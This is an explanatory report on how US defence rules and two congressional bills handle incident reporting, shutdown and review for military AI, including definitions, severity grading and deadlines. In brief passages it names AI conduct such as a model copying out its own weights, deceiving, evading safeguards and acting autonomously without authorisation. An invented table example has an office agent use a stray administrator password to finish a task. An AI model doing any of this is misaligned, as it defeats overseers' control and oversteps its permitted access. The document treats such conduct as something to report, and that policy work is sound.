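# Incident reporting, emergency shutdown and post-incident review for AI in national security use

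## AI in defence and intelligence, and the rules that now govern it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, propose targets, steer drones and boats, shoot down incoming missiles and do a growing share of ordinary office and software work. These systems sometimes fail, and people then have to report the failure (incident reporting), stop the system or limit what it can do (emergency shutdown), and work out what went wrong and decide whether to switch it back on (post-incident review). Governments are still writing the rules for doing this with military AI, although civil aviation has had settled procedures for decades.

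An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, seriously underperforms, or nearly does so with serious results. A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have done so under foreseeable circumstances. An *AI vulnerability* is a weakness that could cause an incident or that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has yet.

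Most of the public record on this comes from the United States. The Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Three kinds of use

A *decision-support system* analyses information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally makes the decision. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence to show an officer possible targets. Many decision-support systems have nothing to do with targeting, such as software that predicts which truck engine will break down next.

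An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have had one kind since the 1980s, an automatic gun that defends a ship at close range. The crew switches it to automatic, and its radar and computer then find an incoming missile and fire, because nobody could aim by hand in the few seconds available. Uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground vehicles that navigate themselves raise many of the same problems even when unarmed, since a heavy boat can sink a smaller one by running into it. The Pentagon wants far more of all these systems. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks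 Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support the command.

An *AI agent* is a general-purpose model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, accounts and data. An agent asked to fix a fault in a supply database might read the files, write a repair, run it and report back, all under the login of the person who asked. Using AI to write code is already common enough that the Pentagon's chief information officer issued rules for it, which took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve any AI change to functions that matter for safety or security, and each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used. An investigator would ask for that record first after an incident.

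### How much the machine decides

The usual American terms for autonomy come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by who picks the target. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*).

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself to the target. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds and tracks possible targets or times the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition sent to hunt any tank of a given model is autonomous.

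An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The ship's gun qualifies as long as a sailor is watching it and can make it cease fire. Other autonomous weapons have no supervisor, perhaps because they work beyond radio range, so control over them depends almost entirely on limits that engineers set beforehand. If a weapon covered by the directive cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the Department of Defense requires it to break off or get more input from its operator, and a weapon without a radio link can only break off.

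The category also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target only objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

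The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or anything that is not a weapon system. On the ordinary reading, that excludes both targeting software and office agents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants to change this. Its paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now itself a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive's rules on testing and deactivation would cover much more software.

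### Why these failures are harder to handle than civilian ones

Secrecy is the obvious difference between reviewing a military AI failure and investigating an airliner crash. Crash investigators publish their findings for every airline to read, but when a military AI system fails, the data, the target and even the operation's existence may be classified. Engineers at the *vendor*, the company that supplies or hosts the model, may understand the fault best but lack the clearance to examine it. A unit in another service that uses the same software may never hear of the problem.

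An enemy can also cause an AI system to fail. The Department of Defense counts any loss of intended function as a "failure", and its list of causes includes human error and coding mistakes as well as jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and tampering with the supply chain. A drone with a navigation bug and a drone receiving false satellite signals can look the same to an operator, but they call for opposite responses. Everyone who uses the software needs a quick warning about a bug, whereas a successful attack gives commanders a reason to keep quiet, because the attacker would learn from a public warning that the attack had worked. An adversary who learns what makes a system shut itself down can also try to trigger a shutdown.

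In war, too, harm is an unreliable sign that a system has failed. If a civilian product kills somebody, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but a weapon that kills somebody may have worked perfectly. The directive therefore uses the idea of an *unintended engagement*, which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. To apply that test, an investigator has to establish what the commander or operator meant to do. The test is awkward to apply to decision-support systems, because an officer who accepts a bad recommendation may have meant to hit a building but been wrong about who was inside.

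Finally, shutting a system down can be more dangerous than leaving it running. An airline that grounds its fleet loses money, but a ship that switches off its missile defence during an attack may lose its crew. The Pentagon accounts for this in its definition of failure, under which minimising the risk means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

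### How reporting, stopping and review depend on one another

Suppose a navy runs forty uncrewed patrol boats on the same navigation software, and one leaves its assigned area and heads for a fishing fleet. The operator uses the *emergency stop* (popularly, a "kill switch"), which is any means of halting an AI system quickly. The boat should then enter its *safe state*, the condition its designers chose for it to be in after an emergency stop. A boat might turn off its engines and hold its fire, while an aircraft, which cannot simply stop, might fly back to base.

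If the stop command also cuts power to the boat's onboard computer, the sensor data from the last few minutes may be lost, and a later review will have little to work with. If the operator restarts the boat and tells no one, the other thirty-nine keep sailing with the same fault. If the operator reports it to someone without authority to halt the fleet, nothing changes until a second boat malfunctions. Without a review that finds the cause, the commander must either keep all forty boats in port or guess that they are safe to send out. *Return to service*, the decision that a stopped system may operate again after correction and retesting, therefore depends on the quality of the investigation. Reviews also affect later reporting, because if the last one ended with punishment for the operator who spoke up, the next operator has a good reason not to report a fault.

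Incident reporting, emergency shutdown and post-incident review all depend on someone monitoring the system. The American evidence on monitoring is limited but not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reported of the October 2026 review. The office that teaches staff the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, a few were at an early stage, and the systems whose officials did not know may still be monitored. But an official who does not know whether monitoring will happen has probably not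 planned what to do with its results.

### The rules

Civilian AI law offers little help because most of it excludes defence or national security uses. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the provider also sells such a system for civilian use, the Act still covers that use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. In the United States, the White House budget office's main memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, does not cover *national security systems*, the government information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or classified work.

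Incident reporting and shutdown for military AI depend on defence rules. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including "governable", which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A 2021 memo added six tenets on oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 is firmer. Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must see proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After fielding, the directive requires monitoring and data collection, but it does not specifically require units to report failures. Where such duties exist, they come from older rules on accidents and cyber incidents.

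In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, and required agencies to keep an inventory of those uses. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance, including the framework.

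NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders faster adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting careful governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum still requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, which complicates any plan for a vendor to shut one down.

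The details were to come later. By 3 September, 90 days after signature, the White House wanted an updated Directive 3000.09, a classified annex, and a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The policy matters most for this report. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for such systems, was to write it with the budget office. It was to include "implementation and reporting requirements", in line with the civilian memorandum M-25-21 as far as appropriate. A joint strategy for AI risk management and standard testing methods were due a month later.

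By early December no public version of the policy had appeared, and the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest public one. The policy may exist in restricted form, since the memorandum does not require agencies to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "reporting requirements" means reports of individual failures or only periodic reports on agencies' compliance. The one hint is that the memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and data losses. The text never uses the phrase again and does not assign the task to any official, though the classified annex may assign it.

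### Two bills in Congress

Two proposals would put parts of this into law. Section 1501 of H.R. 8800, the House's version of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would identify, track, analyse and fix problems in AI systems across the department, from development and testing through purchase to daily operation. The section came from the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and information technology, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The same bill would create a framework for getting new AI models onto Pentagon platforms faster.

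Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would impose controls before a system is used. It would require the department to label certain uses "high-consequence", including AI in nuclear launch, lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations with outside effects. An official at or above the level of an under secretary of defense, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each such use in writing. That official would first check for realistic testing, clear procedures for operators to deactivate or override the system, a fallback if it fails, logs good enough for an investigation, and continuous monitoring after deployment. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use of a new category, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill also defines a class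 of "covered incidents", including the theft of model weights and undisclosed dangerous behaviour by a model.

The House bill has advanced further. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on 4 June, and the full House passed it on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206 and names the thirteen members who crossed party lines, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version by 18 to 9 on 12 June. That version includes a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A vote to open debate on the Senate floor failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, with Democrats objecting to military action involving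 Iran and to the bill's overall cost. Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June, and there is no public sign that it has moved since.

By November, House and Senate negotiators were working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill together with a stopgap budget, ahead of a government funding deadline on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune thought the defence bill was ready to pass if it could be attached to other legislation, but that the negotiators had published no compromise text, and the military budget and limits on action against Iran remained in dispute. It is therefore unknown whether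 section 1501 will survive. Neither bill is law, and both lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

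## Deciding what counts as an incident and how serious it is

The two bills before Congress define an incident in almost opposite ways. The House bill covers what an AI system does, such as causing damage or exceeding its limits. Senator Gillibrand's bill mainly covers what someone does to a model, or what the model turns out to be capable of. A department that adopted only one of these definitions would leave many problems unreported.

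### The House definition

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 print of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines a "covered AI incident" in four clauses.

The harm clause covers an AI system that causes unintended operational, safety or security harm. It sets no minimum severity, so a logistics model that sends rations to the wrong depot could qualify along with a drone that kills a bystander. The word "causes" is hard to apply when the harm results from a person acting on the system's output. If an officer approves a strike on a building that a decision-support system mislabelled, a lawyer could argue that the officer, rather than the system, caused the deaths.

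The limits clause covers a system that operates outside its approved "safety, legal, or mission guardrails", whether or not any harm follows. It works only if somebody has written those limits down. A patrol boat that leaves a harbour, for example, meets the clause only if its approval confines it to that harbour. An office could also record fewer incidents by approving looser limits.

Under the performance clause, an incident occurs when a system materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real use or in realistic conditions. Poor results in a developer's bench tests do not count, which is sensible because those tests are meant to find faults. But the clause sets no baseline for measuring degradation, so if a system never worked well, its poor performance is arguably not an incident under this clause.

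The near-miss clause covers a system that operates in a way that could, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, have caused significant unintended harm. The harm clause omits the word "significant", so a trivial harm counts as an incident only if it happened.

All four clauses describe actions by the AI system, so none would apply if a spy copied a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) without affecting how the model runs. The security hole that let the spy in would probably fall into the bill's separate category for vulnerabilities and systemic issues. The programme would cover only the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency but not the Central Intelligence Agency.

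### Gillibrand's seven categories

The U.S. Senate text of Gillibrand's bill starts from the model and its supplier. Four of its categories concern attacks:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by a model to copy out its own weights
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems, for instance through an insider
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain
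- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a model runs under), safety filters or monitoring systems

A fifth category is the discovery of a serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls, which the House bill would classify under vulnerabilities. A sixth lets the secretary of defense demand notice of anything else when national security requires it.

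The remaining category, "materially concerning model behavior", is the most unusual because it covers capabilities as well as events. It includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action, along with increased capability in hacking, in chemical or biological weapons and in automated AI research. A vendor could trigger this category by finding in a test that a model can do something new, even if the model has done nothing wrong and nobody in the department has noticed anything.

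The category covers only behaviour that had not already been disclosed to the department. Exempting disclosed behaviour avoids repeat reports of known quirks, but it also gives vendors an incentive to disclose, in vague terms, everything their models might conceivably do.

The list mostly omits ordinary failures. If a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the error involves no theft, tampering or deception. It would have to be reported only if it were grave enough to count as materially concerning or if the secretary used the catch-all power to cover it. The duty to report also applies only to contractors that supply frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the secretary has designated as important to national security, so the maker of a drone's navigation software would usually not have to report anything.

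The Senate Armed Services Committee included part of this in its own defence bill, which requires notice of attempts to steal or compromise AI models that the department uses, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026). The draft also includes a repository for tracking AI breakdowns, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If both provisions survived alongside the House programme, the final law could cover both attacks and malfunctions. The law firm Holland & Knight did not include AI incidents among the seven major disputes it listed for the House and Senate negotiators in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which suggests little disagreement over these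 provisions.

### The civilian definition

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a definition of an AI incident for general use. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. These harms are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The OECD also defines two higher grades, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society.

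The OECD definition includes harm caused "directly or indirectly", so the case of the mislabelled building counts as an incident regardless of who approved the strike, because the software contributed to the deaths. The definition also covers harm from a system that works exactly as its owner wants, such as unlawful surveillance. Under the House text, such surveillance would be an incident only if it broke an approved legal limit or caused harm that counted as unintended.

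Armed forces could not adopt the OECD wording unchanged. It has no exception for intended harm, so every successful strike with an AI-guided weapon would count as an incident. It also has no counterpart to the limits clause, so a drone straying over empty sea, where it could not plausibly hurt anyone, would count as neither an incident nor a hazard.

### Five events under both bills

All the events below are invented, and in none of them does anyone get hurt.

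| Event | House bill | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software labels a clinic as a command post, and an analyst notices before anyone plans a strike | Incident (near-miss clause) | Probably not an incident |
| A surveillance drone leaves its approved zone for four minutes, then returns | Incident (limits clause) | Possibly an incident, as unauthorised autonomous action |
| An office agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to finish a routine task | Incident (limits clause), if its approval restricted its access | Incident, as concerning behaviour, unless already disclosed |
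| A foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights from the vendor's servers | Not an incident, but the security hole is probably a vulnerability | Incident (theft of weights, foreign access) |
| A vehicle-recognition system trained on desert images misses half the trucks in a snowy exercise | Incident (performance clause) | Probably not an incident |

The agent with the borrowed password is the only event that clearly falls under both bills, and even that depends on what the approving office and the vendor had documented. If the office that approved the agent wrote that it "may use any account needed for the task", the agent stayed inside its limits, and the House bill would apply only if the agent could have done significant damage. If the vendor had already warned that its model sometimes picks up stray passwords, the Gillibrand bill might not apply.

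### How older scales grade severity

None of these five events would register on the American military's main severity scale. The Department of Defense grades accidents, which it calls mishaps, by injury and cost. A Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Class B starts at $600,000 and also covers a permanent partial disability or an accident that puts three or more people in hospital. Class C starts at $60,000 or an injury that causes someone to miss a day's work, and Class D starts at $25,000. The loss of a small or medium-sized drone does not count as a destroyed aircraft, so its class depends on its price. Damage from direct enemy action does not count as a mishap, which would lead to disputes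 over how to classify the crash of an AI system that an enemy had fed false signals.

Cost classes are quick to apply and hard to dispute, and they let officials compare one year with another. Senator Elizabeth Warren used them in November 2025 to show that Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours had generally risen from 2020 to 2024. But inflation changes how much damage a fixed dollar threshold represents. The Department of Defense doubled the Class A threshold from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 to keep up with inflation, according to its *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), and has since raised it twice more. A crash that did $700,000 of damage was Class A in 1988 and would be Class B today. Between revisions, rising repair costs can push the same damage into a higher class, which may explain some of the rise Warren found.

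The American military uses code words to report events involving nuclear weapons, mainly to identify the kind of event. "Nucflash" means an accidental or unauthorised launch or detonation that could start a war. "Broken Arrow" is an accident without that risk, such as a fire or a conventional explosion that scatters radioactive material. "Empty Quiver" is the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon. "Bent Spear" covers significant incidents that fall short of an accident, and "Dull Sword" covers lesser safety defects.

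The US military's codes for nuclear weapons incidents depend little on the cost of the damage. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so the event would not have registered on the scale used for mishaps, but it was coded as a Bent Spear and led to several inquiries.

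The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 for civilian use, runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident such as Chernobyl). Each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, on damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and on its effects on defence in depth, the layers of protection that keep a fault from becoming a disaster. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level.

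The rating for defence in depth is the most useful part for AI because it covers events that caused no harm. An assessor estimates the worst that could have followed, then counts the safeguards that were still working. The event rates low if several remained, but can reach level 3 if only one did. Level 3 is the highest level for an event without actual consequences. The assessor can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards.

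### Harm done, harm possible or loss of control

Actual harm is a poor guide to how serious an AI failure is, because it depends so much on luck. The drone in the table crossed its boundary over open ground, but the same fault on another day might have taken it across a border or into the path of an airliner. Actual harm still has to set a minimum grade, since nobody would accept a scale that ranked a fatal error below a near miss.

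One alternative is to treat loss of control as serious in itself. *The FRONTIER Act*, a civilian bill from the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as its own category of "critical safety incident", separate from catastrophic harm and the theft of weights. The reasoning carries over to military systems, because an operator who cannot direct a machine cannot limit what it does next. Loss of control works well as a reason to report an incident, but it is a poor measure of severity because it covers such different cases. A quadcopter that ignores its operator for ten seconds and an agent that locks administrators out of a logistics network have both escaped control, but they need different responses.

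The best basis for grading severity is the possible harm, discounted for the safeguards that remained. When the software labelled the clinic as a command post, the worst possible outcome was a strike on patients. The grade should be moderate if a lawyer and a commander would still have examined the target after the analyst, and high if the analyst was the last person to look. The nuclear scale's adjustment for shared causes matters even more for AI, because every unit that runs the same software has the same fault, and the analysts in those units may also be tired.

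Counting the remaining safeguards is less reliable for AI than for nuclear plants. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but few people know how often an analyst who reviews hundreds of recommendations a day will notice a wrong one, so the count may include safeguards that do not work in practice. The people who assign the grade may also prefer a low one. Any grade given in the first days should be provisional, because early grades can be badly wrong even when everyone is honest. Japanese regulators first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after it began.

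The House bill would avoid grading severity by sorting incidents according to whether the response should be local, at programme level or department-wide. Officials would know who should act, but not how serious the incident was, because a minor bug in widely used software could need a wider response than a fatal error in a one-off prototype.

### When a system is expected to be wrong

Recognition software makes mistakes at a rate that testers have measured and commanders have accepted. Suppose testers validate a system that spots military vehicles in drone video and find that 5% of its detections are false alarms. In its first week in the field, the system makes 200 detections, and analysts find 18 false alarms instead of the 10 expected from testing.

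If each detection has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The mean is 200 × 0.05 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. Eighteen errors is therefore 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The exact chance of 18 or more is

P(X ≥ 18) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k), summed from k = 18 to 200 ≈ 0.012

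or about 1 in 83. The observed error rate is 9%, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

One week like that is a good reason to investigate the system, but it does not prove a fault. A unit that runs the same check every week for a year has a 47% chance (1 − 0.988^52) of seeing at least one week with 18 or more errors even if the software has no fault. Among a hundred such units, one or two would raise a false alarm in an average week.

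Officials could raise the trigger to 22 errors, which would cut a healthy unit's chance of a false alert to about 2.5% a year, but they would miss more faults. If the true error rate had doubled to 10%, the weekly count would reach 22 only about one time in three, compared with seven times in ten for a trigger of 18. Pooling the weeks works better than either trigger. A second week with 18 errors would bring the total to 36 in 400, where testers expected 20, and the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in a thousand.

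All this assumes that "5% false alarms" means 5% of detections. Testers often use the phrase to mean the share of harmless objects that the system wrongly flags, and in that case the share of detections that are wrong also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose a system detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 450 correct detections and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of its detections are wrong. In a district where only 100 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 90 correct detections and 45 wrong ones, so a third are wrong, although the software works as well as before. An investigator who sees 18 errors in 200 should find out whether the mix of objects changed before blaming the model.

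Errors also cluster. If all 18 false alarms came from one type of farm truck, they are closer to one mistake repeated 18 times than to 18 independent errors, and the calculation above overstates the evidence that the general error rate has risen. The pattern is still important to record, and under the House bill it might be reportable as a "systemic issue" even if the overall rate stayed at 5%. Counting errors also requires someone to check which detections were wrong, and in combat this often doesn't happen.

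An error rate clearly higher than the tests predicted becomes an incident under the performance clause once the difference is big enough to matter to the mission. Statistical tests cannot determine how big that is. Over 20,000 detections, an error rate of 5.5% would almost certainly be a real change from 5%, but it might make no practical difference. Before fielding a system, officials would do well to set the error count that starts an inquiry and the error rate at which the system is no longer fit for use. If the system's approval includes that error rate, exceeding it also breaches the limits clause, which avoids arguments about what "materially" means.

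Single errors need a different rule, because an accepted error rate does not excuse a mistake that kills someone. A strike on a farm truck is unintended harm even if the false alarm that led to it was one of the ten expected that week. The near-miss clause is more awkward, because every one of those ten false alarms could foreseeably have led to a strike. Under a literal reading, a healthy system would produce ten incidents a week, or 520 a year, from one unit. Gillibrand's bill largely avoids this problem because, unlike the House bill, it exempts behaviour that the vendor has disclosed, which would cover a published error rate.

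One workable reading is that false alarms that the first reviewer catches go into a running tally, and a false alarm gets its own report if it gets past that reviewer or is of a kind the tests did not predict. The clinic would probably still need its own report, because medical sites have special protection under the law of war and a 5% error rate does not capture a system's inability to recognise them.

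### Too many reports

In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), Wiley Rein, a law firm that represents contractors, called the House bill's definitions "incredibly broad" and pointed out that the bill defines neither "harms" nor "AI system". The bill borrows an existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That could include a fairly ordinary forecasting program. Because the programme would also cover development and testing, the firm expects that some companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models.

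There is a safety argument, as well as a commercial one, for not counting every error as an incident. If operators have to file a form for every misread image, they will fill in the forms carelessly or stop filing them, and an important report will wait in a queue behind thousands of trivial ones.

The usual argument for studying near misses is that they provide most of the lessons, because they are far more common than disasters and the people involved are alive to explain them. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, made the best-known version of this argument in 1931, when he estimated that every serious workplace injury came with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety researchers have since disputed his numbers, and nobody has found his original records. Later work also suggests that minor accidents often have different causes from fatal ones, so a unit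 could eliminate hundreds of small errors without making a catastrophe less likely. The Minot flight supports the argument better than Heinrich's ratio does, because a single event with no casualties exposed failures at one step after another in how the Air Force handled its nuclear weapons.

Near misses are therefore most worth collecting when several safeguards failed, and much less so when the first check caught a routine error. A broad definition can cover both if routine errors are reported as weekly totals alongside the number of detections, so that analysts can calculate a rate. Someone still has to read the reports, and the House bill would give that work to one designated official, who would have to standardise them, look for trends and issue alerts. The bill sets no minimum for staff or money.

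## Who must report, to whom and how quickly

An analyst who sees targeting software label a clinic as a command post will probably tell the shift supervisor first. The supervisor may tell the unit's commander, who may tell the office that bought the software, which may tell the vendor. The analyst can discard one bad label, but usually only the vendor can correct the model, and only a senior official can order every other unit to stop relying on it. At each step someone must decide whether the problem is worth reporting, and most of these people have a reason not to report it, such as a mission to finish or a contract to protect.

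The House bill would shorten this chain. The House Armed Services Committee's print would have the secretary of defense require "prompt" reporting of every covered incident and vulnerability to one designated official, so a sergeant would not first have to work out whether a fault was a safety, cyber or purchasing problem. But the bill does not define "prompt". It also does not say who must file the report, a gap that Wiley Rein pointed out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. The secretary could settle both points in regulations, and a flexible deadline has some merit, since a crashed drone is more urgent than a slowly rising error rate. Without such regulations, a unit that held a report for six weeks could claim it had reported promptly.

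### The Gillibrand timetable

Senator Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate sets exact deadlines, but only for companies that supply frontier models. The Pentagon would write the reporting duty into contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment and add it to older contracts within 90 days of enactment.

A vendor would have 72 hours from discovery to report theft of model weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to gain access, a supply-chain compromise or tampering with data and safeguards. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or concerning model behaviour. The seven days would start when the vendor discovers behaviour that the department's guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The bill sets no deadline for incidents that the secretary adds under the catch-all power.

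The shorter deadline for attacks makes sense because intruders may still be inside the network when the vendor finds them, while strange behaviour by a model usually takes longer to confirm. But a model that is evading its safeguards on a military network can be as urgent as an intruder, and the vendor would still have a week to report it.

The first report goes to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. It must include, as far as the vendor knows at the time:

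- what happened, when it happened and when the vendor found out
- the model, system or environment involved
- the actual or suspected method of attack, degradation or misuse
- whether anyone accessed or altered the weights, training data, system prompts, source code, test data or safety systems
- the actual or possible effect on missions, users and decisions
- what the vendor has done to contain, fix or investigate the problem
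- whether the vendor has told any other federal agency

The vendor must send updates as it learns more. The secretary passes the report to the contracting officer, the department's chief AI office, its chief information officer, the under secretary for acquisition, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the head of Cyber Command. The secretary can add recipients, but the list does not include the unit that uses the model. The bill also sets no deadline for passing reports on. Soldiers could therefore go on using a poisoned model for weeks even if the vendor met its 72-hour deadline.

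Congress's two armed services committees would get notice within seven days of the department receiving a report or discovering an incident itself. If everyone used all the time allowed, the committees would learn of a theft ten days after the vendor did, and of a model's dangerous behaviour fourteen days after.

### Deadlines already in force elsewhere

The 72-hour limit comes from existing practice. Pentagon contracts already require companies that hold sensitive defence information to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also keep images of the affected computers for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. But this rule covers compromised networks and data, so a company whose model starts mistaking farm trucks for launchers does not have to report the problem under it if nobody broke in.

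California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a classified contract could override it.

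Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a likely link to the system, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the provider has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry. Purely military systems are exempt, but a defence ministry could usefully adopt the rule on alterations.

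| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | Not specified | One designated Pentagon official | "Prompt" |
| Gillibrand bill | Vendors of frontier models | Under secretary for research and engineering | 72 hours or 7 days |
| Pentagon cyber rule | Defence contractors and subcontractors | Department of Defense | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency office, or police if danger is imminent | 15 days or 24 hours |
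| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulator | 15, 10 or 2 days |

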